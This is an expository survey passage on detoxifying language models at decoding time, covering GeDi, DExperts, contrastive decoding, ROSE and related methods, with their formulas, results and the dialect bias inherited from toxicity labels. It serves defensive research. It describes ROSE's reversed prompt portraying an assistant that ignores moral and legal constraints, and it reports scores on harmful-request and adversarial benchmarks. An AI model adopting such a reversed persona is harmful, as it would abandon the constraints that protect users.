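The neutral word's chance of being non-toxic is 14 times the insult's, and squaring that ratio gives 196. If the steered model gave the two words equal probabilities, the neutral word ends up about 196 times as likely as the insult. If the steered model had instead made the insult ten times as likely as the neutral word, the neutral word would still end up nearly twenty times as likely as the insult.

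The ratio depends heavily on the assumption about the earlier text. Before squaring, it would be about 39 instead of 14 if that text were 100 times as likely under the toxic code, and only 1.2 if the text were 100 times as likely under the non-toxic code. GeDi therefore has its strongest effect when the text already looks toxic, which is where self-debiasing had trouble.

The example also leaves out a correction for length. Over a long text, small differences between the codes multiply until the class probability is almost exactly 0 or 1 whatever the next token is, and the helper can no longer separate the candidates. Krause and colleagues countered this by raising the probability of the sequence to the power $1/t$, where $t$ is its current length. At the twentieth token, this shrinks the ratio of 14 to about 1.10, and with $\omega = 2$ the neutral word would be only 1.2 times as likely as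 the insult. This helps explain why they used $\omega = 30$ in practice, which looks far too large next to the simple example. With the correction, that value makes the neutral word about 17 times as likely.

Weighting leaves a little probability on many unsuitable tokens, so the program then applies a filter. It ranks the tokens by their chance of being non-toxic and keeps the highest-ranked ones until they hold a set share of the weighted probability. It also keeps any other token whose chance of being non-toxic exceeds a second threshold, since there is no reason to exclude a token that the helper rates as safe. The program then sets the probability of every other token to zero and rescales the probabilities of the tokens it kept.

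### Training the helper

A helper that predicts comments well is not necessarily good at telling the two classes apart. Most words in a toxic comment are ordinary, and a model can reduce its prediction error a great deal by learning grammar and subject matter, which both classes share. Krause and colleagues therefore mixed two losses:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_g + (1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_d$$

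The generative loss $\mathcal{L}_g$ is the usual language-modeling loss, the average of $-\log P_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t}, c)$ over the tokens of a comment, where $c$ is the comment's correct code. The discriminative loss is $\mathcal{L}_d = -\log P_\theta(c \mid x_{1:T})$, where $T$ is the comment's length. It falls as the comment becomes more likely under the correct code relative to the other code. The constant $\lambda$ balances the two losses, and $\lambda = 1$ gives purely generative training.

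### Results on toxicity and speed

For the detoxification experiment, Krause and colleagues tuned GPT2-medium on labelled comments from Jigsaw and used it to steer GPT2-XL, a model about four times as large. Human raters scored 100 samples from each model for toxicity on a scale from 1 to 3.

| Model | Average toxicity (1 to 3) |
|---|---|
| GPT2-XL, unsteered | 1.45 |
| GPT2-XL with GeDi, mixed loss | 1.17 |
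| GPT2-XL with GeDi, generative loss only | 1.13 |

The lowest possible score is 1, so GeDi removed 60 to 70% of the toxicity measurable on the scale. The mixed loss had no visible benefit here. The two helpers differ by a total of four rating points across 100 samples, which is too little to rank them. The experiment is small, but people scored the samples, so the result does not depend on Perspective API. Krause and colleagues report no loss of linguistic quality, but Liu and colleagues later used automatic measures and found a considerable rise in perplexity.

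GeDi was also more than 30 times as fast as PPLM ("plug and play language models"), the leading earlier method for steering a trained model. PPLM attaches a toxicity classifier to the steered model's hidden states, the vectors it computes while reading. Before choosing each token, PPLM calculates a change to those vectors that would lower the classifier's toxicity score, applies it, and repeats the process several times. GeDi adds only the two runs of a smaller model per token.

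### Where the knowledge sits

PPLM's classifier can use only distinctions that the steered model already represents. GeDi needs only a next-token distribution from the steered model, which does not have to recognise an insult or respond to a description of one. However, the steered model and the class-conditional model must divide text into the same tokens, because GeDi matches their probabilities token by token.

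GeDi's knowledge of toxicity comes from the labelled comments, which contain toxic text and record which comments people considered toxic, and from the helper's own pretraining. The helper, GPT2-medium, was pretrained on the same unfiltered web text as the rest of the GPT-2 family, so it had learned a good deal about insults before it was trained on the labelled comments. Krause and colleagues did not test a helper pretrained on clean text, so we cannot tell from their results how much each source contributes. Filtering only the steered model's pretraining data would leave both sources intact.

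### Errors that come from the labels

A helper trained on people's labels also learns the mistakes in those labels. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) measured the consequences for four methods: GeDi, PPLM, further training on non-toxic text, and a filter that generates ten continuations and returns the least toxic. The researchers detoxified GPT-2 Medium, with GPT-2 Small as GeDi's helper, and took all the labels from Civil Comments, a Jigsaw collection of online news comments.

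The test texts included harmless tweets with the same content in African American English and white-aligned English. A third set mentioned minority identities with words such as "gay" or "Muslim". Perplexity rose on all three sets, but more on the tweets in African American English and the texts with identity terms. For example, PPLM multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on white-aligned English and by 4.3 on identity mentions.

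For GeDi, Xu and colleagues also varied the steering strength. Unsteered GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on African American English as on white-aligned English. Under strong guidance, the ratio reached almost 400. Perplexity is exponential in cross-entropy loss, so this overstates the practical difference, but the gap in loss was still large, growing from about 1.1 to 6 per token. The usual setting, $\omega = 30$, made perplexity nearly infinite, so the main perplexity comparison used 0.3. Perplexity can become nearly infinite when the model gives almost no probability to a few words, even if it can still write acceptable text.

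The human ratings are therefore more informative. Crowdworkers saw the first half of a tweet with two continuations, one by ordinary GPT-2 and one by a steered version, and chose the better one. Three people judged each pair, and each dialect had 50 prompts. Every method reduced toxicity, but more than 80% of annotators found GeDi's continuations less relevant to the topic than GPT-2's. On prompts in African American English, they preferred GeDi for relevance only half as often as on white-aligned prompts. In one example, the writer describes confronting a man who was disrespecting a woman. GeDi continued the white-aligned version with a clumsy but related remark about what she should wear, and the African American English version with a fragment about an unlimited number of visitors.

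Xu and colleagues trace the damage to the labels. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) provide the best evidence for this in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, a study of two widely used collections of labelled tweets. In one, the "offensive" label correlated with African American English at 0.42. A classifier trained on that collection marked 46% of the inoffensive tweets in the dialect as offensive, compared with 9% of those in white-aligned English. Perspective API had the same problem. It gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6%, and "I saw his ass yesterday", which means the same in African American English, a score of 95%.

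Part of the error arises when people label the tweets. Sap and colleagues asked crowdworkers whether tweets in the dialect could offend anyone, counting "no" as 0, "maybe" as 0.5 and "yes" as 1. The answers averaged 0.55 when workers saw only the tweet and 0.44 when they were also told its dialect. Three quarters of the workers were white, and some may have softened their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced. The rest of the error comes from the choice of texts. Many hateful comments are about minorities, so words for them appear far more often in toxic examples than in a fair sample of ordinary speech.

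GeDi can compound such an error because its class probability covers the whole text, not just the next token. If the helper associates a dialect with the toxic code, a prompt in that dialect looks toxic from the start, and the guidance then becomes stronger for every later word. This explanation would fit the ratings, but none of these studies tested it.

Xu and colleagues also did not retrain their helper on corrected labels. Some of the loss must come from moving from news comments to tweets, as they acknowledge, and African American English may be further from news comments than white-aligned English. An unfamiliar dialect could make the helper's class probabilities erratic even if every label were right. The labels probably caused much of the loss, but this experiment does not measure how much.

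Welbl and colleagues found a similar pattern without GeDi. They used Perspective API to filter C4 before pretraining, and the resulting model was worse at predicting all the texts they tried. The decline was largest on African American English and on text about marginalised groups. Perspective API still scored some of the model's outputs as toxic, and 30% of those contained the word "gay".

People also rated continuations of tweets in the two dialects. By Perspective API's scores, the filtered model's toxicity probability was 0.22 after African American prompts and 0.14 after white-aligned ones. The human raters' average toxicity scores were 0.02 and 0.04, a difference within the margin of error. Much of the gap in Perspective API's scores therefore seems to be classifier error. The same error can steer a model away from a dialect and then make its remaining output in that dialect look toxic.

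### Later evidence and attempted remedies

Newer systems still have trouble telling harmful statements from harmless ones with similar wording. In *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) tested five open moderation systems in eleven languages, including two current models built for moderation. The systems did worse than individual native speakers in 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language. Two of the three authors work for Tuteliq, a content-safety company, which has an interest in showing that existing tools are inadequate.

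The evidence on reward models, which score a language model's answers during tuning, is more mixed. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) found that 17 reward models' agreement with human preferences was about 4 points lower for texts in African American English. All 17 also scored mainstream English answers higher than machine translations of them into the dialect. But when people had written both versions, 11 of the 17 slightly favoured the dialect version. Most of these examples paired a real tweet in African American English with a person's rewrite in mainstream English. The lower scores for the machine translations may thus reflect awkward wording as well as dialect.

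One remedy is to change who labels the text. *ModelCitizens* (2025) collects toxicity labels from members of the group that a text is about and from outsiders, and treats the members' judgement as the standard. According to the paper, a Llama-based classifier tuned on these labels outperformed existing classifiers by 5.5% on the project's own test set, and accuracy improved for every identity group. A GeDi helper could be trained on such labels without changing the method, but this alone would not fix errors in dialects that the dataset doesn't cover.

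Another approach is to keep the labels and change the training. Surana (2026) did this in *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention*, using Civil Comments, the source of the labels in the GeDi test by Xu and colleagues. An ordinary classifier had an AUC of 0.94 overall, but 0.80 for ranking toxic comments that mentioned no identity above harmless comments about gay or lesbian people. Giving more weight to rare groups in training raised the latter to 0.92.

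However, the reweighted classifier gave 4.3% of the harmless comments about gay or lesbian people a toxicity score above 0.99, whereas the ordinary classifier scored none of them that high. This was only a handful of comments, since the test set had just 129 about this group, but similar errors appeared for two other groups. Such confident mistakes would be especially damaging in GeDi because the exponent $\omega$ magnifies them.

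Diaconescu, Slănină and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Global Norm*, instead gave up the idea of one standard of toxicity for everyone. In their variant of classifier-guided decoding, the program takes the few most probable next tokens from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and scores each continuation with Detoxify, the open classifier trained on Jigsaw's comments. It then lowers the logit $z$ of each token $v$ in proportion to the kinds of toxicity that a particular user dislikes:

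$$z'[v] = z[v] - \alpha \sum_{c=1}^{6} s_c\,\tau_c(v)$$

Here $\tau_c(v)$ is Detoxify's score for category $c$ (such as insults or threats), $s_c$ is the user's sensitivity to that category, and $\alpha$ is the steering strength. Without a class-conditional helper, the program has to run the classifier on every candidate, so it considers only a short list.

On 200 prompts, this brought the answers' toxicity scores 34% closer to those of the answers users had preferred. Adding instructions and examples to the prompt achieved 47%, the best of seven methods, but partly by making the text milder for everyone. Classifier guidance concentrated its smaller reductions on the categories each user was most sensitive to. The results differed between demographic groups, and in one case steering moved the answers further from what users preferred. Diaconescu and colleagues inferred each user's sensitivities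 from Perspective API's scores of answers the user had rated, so any error in how the service scores a dialect carries over into the profiles.

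## DExperts: adding an expert and subtracting an anti-expert

In DExperts, Liu and colleagues tune one pretrained language model, the expert, on harmless online comments and another, the anti-expert, on toxic ones. They then add the expert's predictions directly to the steered model's logits and subtract the anti-expert's, rather than using class probabilities as GeDi does.

### Combining three models

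All three models process the same text and compute logits for the next token: $z_t$ for the steered model, $z_t^+$ for the expert and $z_t^-$ for the anti-expert. The program combines them before applying softmax:

$$\tilde{P}(X_t \mid x_{<t}) = \text{softmax}\big(z_t + \alpha\,(z_t^+ - z_t^-)\big)$$

The constant $\alpha$ sets the steering strength. Adding logits amounts to multiplying probabilities, so the same rule can be written as

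$$\tilde{P}(X_t \mid x_{<t}) \propto P(X_t \mid x_{<t}) \left(\frac{P^+(X_t \mid x_{<t})}{P^-(X_t \mid x_{<t})}\right)^{\alpha}$$

Whatever the expert and anti-expert have in common cancels out of the ratio, so only the differences between polite and toxic comments affect the adjustment. If both models give "the" a probability of 0.3, the ratio is 1 and the score for "the" doesn't change.

Take an invented pair of words, with $\alpha = 2$:

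| Next word | Expert | Anti-expert | Ratio | Ratio squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insult | 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.0025 |
| Neutral word | 0.02 | 0.01 | 2 | 4 |

If the model being steered gives the two words equal probabilities, DExperts makes the neutral word 1,600 times as likely as the insult. In the GeDi example, the same probabilities and an exponent of 2 made it only 196 times as likely. The preference is smaller because, with equal priors and no evidence from earlier text, GeDi uses the class probability $r/(1+r)$, where $r$ is the ratio in the table. This barely changes the value for the insult (0.048 instead of 0.05) but lowers the value for the neutral word from 2 to 0.667.

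A class probability cannot exceed 1, so GeDi barely distinguishes between clearly safe words. For example, words with ratios of 20 and 200 have class probabilities of 0.95 and 0.995. The ratio has no upper limit, and DExperts would multiply the probabilities of those two words by 400 and 40,000. DExperts therefore raises the probability of words that are more likely under the expert, as well as lowering the probability of words that are more likely under the anti-expert.

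### Cutting the candidate list first

Without a ceiling, the ratio can also promote nonsense. Suppose a stray token has a probability of 0.000001 in the steered model, 0.00001 in the expert and 0.00000001 in the anti-expert. The ratio is 1,000, which is based on two tiny and probably unreliable numbers, and its square is a million. The stray token's weight before rescaling is then 1, while a sensible neutral word with a probability of 0.1 and a ratio of 2 has a weight of only 0.4.

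Liu and colleagues prevent this by cutting the candidate list before they apply the expert and anti-expert. They keep the steered model's most likely tokens, up to 90% of its probability, and set every other logit to minus infinity, so no finite adjustment can bring those tokens back. If they made the cut after combining the models, the stray token would already be at the top of the list and would survive.

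The cut also restricts the expert and anti-expert to reweighting words that the steered model already rates as plausible. If a prompt leaves only threatening words on the list, the expert has no safe word to promote.

### Results on non-toxic prompts

Liu and colleagues steered GPT-2 Large with experts and anti-experts fine-tuned from three sizes of GPT-2 on comments from a Jigsaw collection. A comment counted as toxic if at least half of its annotators had called it toxic, and as non-toxic only if none had. This gave about 160,000 toxic comments and 1.4 million non-toxic ones. Each model then generated 25 continuations of each of 10,000 non-toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, with $\alpha = 2$ for DExperts.

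The comparison included DAPT (domain-adaptive pretraining), the further training on clean web text that Gehman and colleagues had tried on a smaller GPT-2. In the table, "variety" is the number of distinct three-word sequences divided by the length of the output.

| Model | Toxicity probability | Average maximum toxicity | Perplexity | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, unsteered | 0.520 | 0.527 | 25.45 | 0.85 |
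| Non-toxic expert alone | 0.464 | 0.485 | 40.61 | 0.86 |
| DAPT | 0.360 | 0.428 | 31.21 | 0.84 |
| GeDi | 0.217 | 0.363 | 60.03 | 0.83 |
| DExperts, anti-expert only | 0.191 | 0.352 | 52.02 | 0.73 |
| DExperts, small helpers | 0.118 | 0.302 | 38.20 | 0.83 |
| DExperts, large helpers | 0.128 | 0.314 | 32.41 | 0.84 |

With small helpers, the toxicity probability fell by 77%. If the 25 continuations of a prompt were independent, this would mean the share of toxic continuations fell from about 2.9% to 0.5%. Large helpers did no better on toxicity but raised perplexity less. Generating a continuation took 2 to 3.5 times as long as with GPT-2 alone, depending on helper size.

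These scores are from 2021. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, rescored the published outputs and got lower scores. A table in *Goodtriever* (Pozzobon, Ermiş and colleagues, 2023) gives a toxicity probability of 0.25 for GPT-2 Large, 0.09 for DAPT, 0.06 for GeDi and 0.02 for a new run of DExperts. The order is the same as in 2021, but DAPT reduces GPT-2's toxicity probability by 64% on the newer scores, compared with 31% on the older ones.

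The ranking of DExperts and GeDi reverses on toxic prompts, which Liu and colleagues did not use in this test. *PG-CE* (2025) compares the two methods on GPT-2 Large with both kinds of prompt. On non-toxic prompts, the toxicity probability was 10.0% for DExperts and 24.8% for GeDi. On toxic prompts, it was 42.2% for DExperts and 34.2% for GeDi, though GeDi had a higher perplexity.

The two formulas may explain this. GeDi steers hardest when the text already looks toxic, but DExperts compares only the expert's and anti-expert's next-token predictions. After a sufficiently hostile prompt, even the expert may predict more hostility, which would move the ratio of their probabilities towards 1 and weaken the steering. Nobody seems to have tested this.

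Liu and colleagues also had people compare the large-helper version of DExperts with four alternatives on 120 non-toxic prompts. Three raters judged each of 960 pairs of continuations. They chose DExperts as less toxic more often than each alternative, and found it as fluent as unsteered GPT-2. They rated DExperts less toxic than GPT-2 only 10% more often than the reverse, but a large margin was hardly possible because most continuations of non-toxic prompts are harmless without steering.

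They also used the GPT-2 helpers to steer GPT-3 Ada, which they could reach only through OpenAI's interface. The interface returned just the 100 most likely tokens at each step, so they adjusted only those. The toxicity probability fell from 0.515 to 0.111, about as far as with GPT-2. The helpers therefore do not have to come from the steered model. As with GeDi, though, they must use the same tokens as that model. Lu, Isonuma and colleagues (2025) point out in *UNIDETOX* that a steered model with different tokens would need its own toxic model.

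### What each helper contributes

When Liu and colleagues generated text directly from the non-toxic expert, its toxicity probability was only 11% lower than GPT-2's, even though they had tuned it on 92 million tokens of comments that no annotator had marked as toxic. Its output also had a much higher perplexity, perhaps because it tended to turn every prompt into an online comment. DAPT used fewer tokens, 63 million, and did better on both measures. Its clean text came from the same kind of web pages as the prompts, so training on it did not change the model's style. Still, tuning on either kind of clean text had much less effect than subtracting a model tuned on toxic comments.

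In the anti-expert-only version, the steered model takes the expert's place in the formula:

$$\tilde{P}(X_t \mid x_{<t}) = \text{softmax}\big((1+\alpha)\,z_t - \alpha\,z_t^-\big)$$

This version lowered the toxicity probability by 63%, slightly more than GeDi, without using any labelled examples of harmless text. Most of the benefit of DExperts therefore comes from the anti-expert. However, the perplexity was twice that of unsteered GPT-2, and the output was clearly less varied.

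Liu and colleagues attribute the drawback to a less effective contrast. The anti-expert was tuned on toxic comments, so it differs from the steered model in both toxicity and type of text. Suppose a word is common in news articles but rare in comments, with a probability of 0.02 in the steered model and 0.002 in the anti-expert. The program multiplies the word's probability by 100, although the word has nothing to do with toxicity. An expert tuned on polite comments also gives the word a low probability, so adding one removes most of the unwanted boost.

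Using an anti-expert alone works less well when the goal is narrow. In a parallel experiment, Liu and colleagues used movie reviews to steer GPT-2 towards positive sentiment on prompts it always continued negatively. With both the expert and the anti-expert, 36% of the continuations were positive, compared with 4% with only the negative anti-expert. Avoiding insults is easier because most prompts have many harmless continuations, all of which are acceptable.

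### How few toxic comments are enough

Toxic comments can be hard to collect, especially for a definition of harmful language that no existing dataset covers. Liu and colleagues therefore retrained the expert and anti-expert on smaller and smaller samples, down to 40,960 tokens each. For the anti-expert, that was about 650 comments, less than 0.4% of the full set, and tuning took around three minutes on one graphics processor.

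On 1,000 prompts, these helpers reduced average maximum toxicity from about 0.53 to roughly the level of GeDi, which scored 0.363 in the main experiment. Larger samples lowered it further. The method therefore seems to need very little toxic text. A developer could apparently filter the steered model's pretraining data as strictly as they liked, then fine-tune a helper on a few hundred labelled comments, and the method would still be effective.

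This inference seems sound for the steered model. Like GeDi, DExperts needs only the steered model's next-token distribution, and a model that gives insults almost no probability will rarely have one on its candidate list. *Detoxifying Language Models with a Toxic Corpus* (Park and Rudzicz, 2022) comes closest to testing the inference. Park and Rudzicz first trained the smallest GPT-2 further on the least toxic 5% of OpenWebText, which cut its share of toxic continuations on very difficult prompts from 38.9% to 11.2%. Contrasting this cleaner model with one trained on toxic web pages lowered the share to 5.8%. This is only partial support, because the cleaner model had still seen plenty of toxic text in its original pretraining.

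### What the anti-expert inherits from pretraining

The inference is weaker for the anti-expert. Like GeDi's helper, it started as a GPT-2 model pretrained on unfiltered web text. The 650 comments may have taught it what toxic language is, or merely made it more likely to produce toxic language that GPT-2 had already learned.

Park and Rudzicz used Perspective API to score a random third of OpenWebText, the public replica of GPT-2's training corpus. The most toxic 2% of that sample had an average toxicity score of 66% and took up 376 megabytes, roughly 2,000 times as much text as the 650 comments.

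A simple model shows how so few comments could have such a large effect. Suppose GPT-2's predictions are a mixture of a polite distribution and a toxic one:

$$P(x) = (1-w)\,P_{\text{polite}}(x) + w\,P_{\text{toxic}}(x)$$

An insult might have a probability of 0.001 in the polite distribution and 0.05 in the toxic one. With a weight of $w = 0.02$ on the toxic distribution, its overall probability is about 0.002. If tuning raises $w$ to 0.8, the probability becomes 0.04, about 20 times as high. A few hundred comments are plenty to change $w$, since it is a single number. Raising it also makes every other insult in the toxic distribution more likely, including those absent from the comments. A model pretrained on perfectly clean text would have no toxic distribution to give more weight to, so it would have to learn one from the comments.

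The two-part mixture is simpler than a real network, but the example suggests a test. If the anti-expert raises the probability of slurs that never occur in its 650 comments, it probably learned them in pretraining. Liu and colleagues did not report such a test. They do note that the toxic comments are a different kind of text from GPT-2's training data, so tuning must have taught the model something, though possibly little more than the style of a comment section.

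Another result from Park and Rudzicz fits the idea that GPT-2 already had the knowledge. They trained the smallest GPT-2 further on the most toxic 2% or 5% of their web pages, which amounted to hundreds of megabytes of text. They then used this model in the decoding rule from self-debiasing, in place of the prompt that invites toxic text. Toxic continuations fell from 38.9% to 32.0% and 29.5%, respectively. Ordinary self-debiasing, which needs only a one-sentence prompt, reached 31.7%, so the two methods worked about equally well. But both used the same decay rule, which barely suppresses rare words, and this may have limited the benefit of the further-trained model.

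*Goodtriever* provides some evidence on the other side, because it uses the DExperts formula without tuning any helper. Pozzobon and colleagues build one store from toxic comments and another from harmless ones. For every position in a comment, the store holds the vector that the steered model computes for the preceding text, paired with the token that came next. During generation, the program looks up the 1,024 most similar contexts in each store and turns the tokens that followed them into a next-token distribution. The toxic store's distribution replaces the anti-expert's, and the harmless store's replaces the expert's. The toxic words come straight from the comments, so in this respect the method does not depend on what a helper learned in pretraining.

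With the full stores, GPT-2 Large's toxicity probability fell from 0.25 to 0.04. With only 10,000 tokens of toxic comments, average maximum toxicity was still just 0.23 or 0.24, compared with 0.39 for unsteered GPT-2, although this test used only 100 prompts. The wording also became more repetitive, which may explain some of the apparent detoxification. Pozzobon and colleagues suspect that a small toxic store makes the model repeat a few safe sentences. *Goodtriever* also uses GPT-2's own vectors to search for similar contexts, so the steered model's pretraining matters in a way that it doesn't for DExperts. A model that had never encountered an insult might be worse at recognising where one is likely to follow.

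Surana, Rathod and Kurra Satishkumar (2026) replicated DExperts in *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models*, using the original small expert and anti-expert to steer GPT-2 Small. On RealToxicityPrompts, the share of toxic continuations fell from 4.2% to zero. On prompts from ToxiGen, where the hostility is mostly implicit, 1.5% of the steered continuations were toxic. They suggest that the comments used to train the anti-expert contained too little implicit hate. If so, tuning did not bring out everything GPT-2 had learned about hostile language. But they report no figure for unsteered GPT-2 on ToxiGen and allowed longer continuations there, so the 1.5% may only reflect a harder test.

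### Evidence from filtered models in other fields

Studies of filtered models in other fields suggest that a little tuning does not always make up for missing pretraining data. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) filtered text about dangerous biology out of the pretraining data of 6.9-billion-parameter models and reports that the suppression held through as many as 305 million tokens of further training meant to undo it. That is more than 7,000 times the 40,960 tokens that sufficed for the small anti-expert.

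*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment closer to the question here, because it holds the tuning data fixed and varies the pretraining. The models predict the effects of changes to proteins, and one of them was pretrained without viral proteins. Before tuning, the filtered model's predictions for viral proteins had a rank correlation with laboratory measurements 0.116 lower than the unfiltered model's. Tuning both models on the same data reduced this gap by a little under half, to 0.063. The remaining difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

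If toxic language behaved the same way, an anti-expert tuned from a clean model would work, but less well than one tuned from GPT-2. The analogy may be too pessimistic, because virology is a large body of specialised knowledge, while insults mostly use ordinary words and grammar. A model trained on harmless text about pigs, rubbish and stupidity already has much of the knowledge it needs, and 650 examples might be enough to teach it how people use these words as insults.

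The speed of learning might help distinguish the two explanations. *DETER* (2026) measures how many tokens of medical text a model needs before it predicts medical papers as well as an unfiltered model does. When developers had suppressed medical knowledge only after pretraining, the model's error on medical text dropped steeply at the start of tuning, as expected if the model still had the knowledge. Liu and colleagues saved their helpers at every fifth of the tuning run, but all the helpers came from ordinary GPT-2, so there is no clean model to compare them with.

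No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tuned an anti-expert from a filtered model. Suitable models exist. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) pretrained otherwise similar models with and without text from 4chan, but tested prompting, activation steering and two kinds of tuning instead. A direct test would tune one anti-expert from each model on the same 650 comments, pair each with an expert tuned from the same model, and use each pair to steer the same third model. Equal results would mean that the knowledge comes from the comments. If the pair from the model trained without 4chan text did much worse, that would mean DExperts depends on toxic text in the helper models' pretraining data rather than the steered model's. A developer could still meet that requirement by tuning the anti-expert from an older unfiltered model that uses the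 same tokens.

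## Contrastive decoding against a toxic distribution

*Contrastive Decoding* (Li, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022), published a year after DExperts, applied the same kind of subtraction to two ordinary language models to produce better prose. Its experiments did not involve toxicity. Later researchers adapted the formula for detoxification by replacing one of the models with a source of toxic predictions.

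### Subtracting a smaller model

A large model that always continues with its most probable words soon repeats itself. Drawing words at random avoids the repetition, but the text tends to wander off its topic. Li and colleagues noticed that small models have both faults to a greater degree. They therefore score each candidate token by how much more probable it is under a large model than under a small one:

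$$s(v) = \log P_{\text{large}}(v \mid x_{<t}) - \log P_{\text{small}}(v \mid x_{<t})$$

In one example, the text has already mentioned Honolulu and Hawaii, and the large model is likely to repeat them. The year 1961 would be a better continuation, but the large model gives it a probability of only 0.1. The small model gives the repetition a much higher probability than 1961, so subtracting its scores from the large model's puts 1961 first.

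The pairs were OPT-13B with OPT-125M, which is about a hundredth of its size, and GPT-2 XL with GPT-2 Small. None of the models needed further training. Human raters preferred the contrastive text for coherence 2.6 times as often as they preferred text from ordinary sampling.

### Why the score needs a plausibility limit

The small model predicts many things correctly, including most grammar, and the score penalises those too. For example, GPT-2 splits "unicorn" into two tokens. After the first, both models give the second a probability of about 0.99, so its score is 0.0006, lower than the scores of many bad continuations.

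Like the ratio in DExperts, the score can be high for nonsense tokens. In the Hawaii example, the large model gives the token "NetMessage" a probability of 0.000000003, and the small model gives it an even smaller one. The difference between the logarithms is 10.6, the highest score of any token.

Li and colleagues solve both problems by considering only tokens that are reasonably probable under the large model:

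$$\mathcal{V} = \{\, v : P_{\text{large}}(v \mid x_{<t}) \geq \alpha \max_{w} P_{\text{large}}(w \mid x_{<t}) \,\}$$

With the paper's setting of $\alpha = 0.1$, a token is considered only if it is at least a tenth as probable as the most likely token. This rules out "NetMessage". The second half of "unicorn" is the only token that qualifies in its context, so it is chosen despite its low score. Removing the limit raised the perplexity of the output from 18 to about 200,000 and lowered MAUVE, a measure from 0 to 1 of how closely generated text resembles human text, from 0.92 to 0.01.

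For detoxification, the limit has the same drawback as the cut in DExperts, because contrast cannot remove an insult when it is the only candidate. With $\alpha = 0.1$, this happens whenever the insult's probability is above about 91%.

The choice of subtracted model also matters. Li and colleagues got highly repetitive text when they used the same model as both the main and the subtracted model, because there was no contrast between the two. A trigram model, which predicts each word from only the previous two, also worked poorly, with a MAUVE of 0.73, because its mistakes are too crude to resemble those of a large model. The subtracted distribution has to contain the fault one wants to avoid, which for detoxification means toxic predictions.

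### A reversed prompt as the source

One way to get such predictions is to ask the steered model for them. Zhong, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *ROSE Doesn't Do That*, run the same model twice for every token. The first run has a system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the user's question, that asks for safe and respectful answers. The second has a reversed prompt, which describes a disrespectful and dishonest assistant that ignores moral and legal constraints. The program then combines the two sets of logits:

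$$\tilde{P}(X_t \mid x_{<t}) = \text{softmax}\big(z_t^{\text{safe}} - \alpha\, z_t^{\text{reversed}}\big)$$

Like self-debiasing, ROSE prompts the model for unwanted text in order to avoid it. But its subtraction changes the score of every token, and the distribution it subtracts from also has a prompt. Zhong and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.5 for written answers and always pick the highest-scoring token. They set no plausibility limit, but the low weight gives some protection against implausible tokens. With the probabilities from Li's example, "NetMessage" would score −4.5, well below the −0.6 of a word with a probability of 0.3 under both prompts.

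ROSE was tested on Alpaca, a version of Llama 2 tuned to follow instructions but not specially tuned for safety. ChatGPT judged the answers to harmful questions. The table shows the percentage of safe answers or, for XSTest, of refusals.

| Model and test | Safe prompt only | Reversed prompt only | ROSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, DangerousQA | 69.0 | 24.0 | 76.5 |
| Alpaca-7B, HarmfulQA | 66.7 | 36.8 | 75.5 |
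| Alpaca-7B, XSTest | 76.5 | 63.0 | 88.0 |
| Alpaca-13B, DangerousQA | 71.5 | 18.0 | 85.0 |
| Alpaca-13B, HarmfulQA | 60.3 | 26.4 | 74.3 |
| Alpaca-13B, XSTest | 74.5 | 47.0 | 85.5 |

Many of these questions ask for help with something illegal or dangerous, so a good score mostly reflects refusals, not polite language. ROSE also raised the base model Llama 2 7B's accuracy from 56.5% to 63.0% on CValues, a multiple-choice test of responsible behaviour. The three tuned versions gained less. Some of what ROSE uses is therefore present before instruction tuning.

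It is less clear that ROSE uses knowledge of toxic text. Zhong and colleagues also tried replacing the reversed prompt with a nonsense prompt about a pineapple-scented juggler. On CValues, Alpaca-7B scored 68.8% with ordinary decoding, 71.7% with the nonsense prompt and 72.5% with the proper reversed prompt, so the nonsense prompt produced about four fifths of the gain. The contrast probably strengthens whatever the safe prompt adds, so almost any other prompt would work for the comparison.

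In *Adversarial Contrastive Decoding*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found much the same on seven models and five sets of harmful requests. With a safe prompt alone, 71.4% of the answers were harmless. Subtracting the model's predictions without a system prompt raised this to 85.4%. Subtracting its predictions with a handwritten reversed prompt instead gave 84.4%.

They raised this to 92.4% by replacing both prompts with vectors optimised on 600 questions and answers. Optimisation took under three minutes per model. But when they subtracted the model's predictions with the harmful vectors from its predictions with no safe prompt, only 10 to 23% of answers were harmless in the two models they tried. Most of the benefit evidently depends on the safe prompt, so a gain from ROSE is weak evidence that the model predicted toxic words and the program removed them.

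Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DSCD*, look for the toxic predictions inside the model instead. A language model computes its output in layers, and a program can apply the final output step to an earlier layer to get a provisional next-token distribution. The method picks out several layers:

1. The "toxic layer" $T$ is the one whose vectors differ most between a safe and an unsafe answer.
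2. The "safety layer" $S$ is the one whose next-token distribution differs most from that of the toxic layer.
3. The "hallucination layer" $H$ is the one whose distribution differs most from that of the output layer $E$.

The program combines the first three into $q_B = q_H - q_S + q_T$ and scores each plausible token by $\log q_E - \log q_B$. On SafeEdit, a set of adversarial requests, the average share of safe answers rose from 36.0% to 50.9% for an uncensored Llama 2 chat model and from 42.1% to 57.9% for Qwen2-7B-Instruct. Ordinary safety tuning raised the Llama model's share to 71.8% but made its output much less fluent.

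The procedure does not justify the labels on the layers. The difference between two answers is always largest at some layer, so Dong and colleagues would find a "toxic layer" even in a model with no representation of toxicity.

### UniDetox: turning the contrast into training text

Lu and colleagues avoid both the extra computation for every token and the need for matching tokens by using contrastive decoding only once, to write a training text:

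1. They tune a copy of GPT-2 XL on about 25,000 examples of hate speech.
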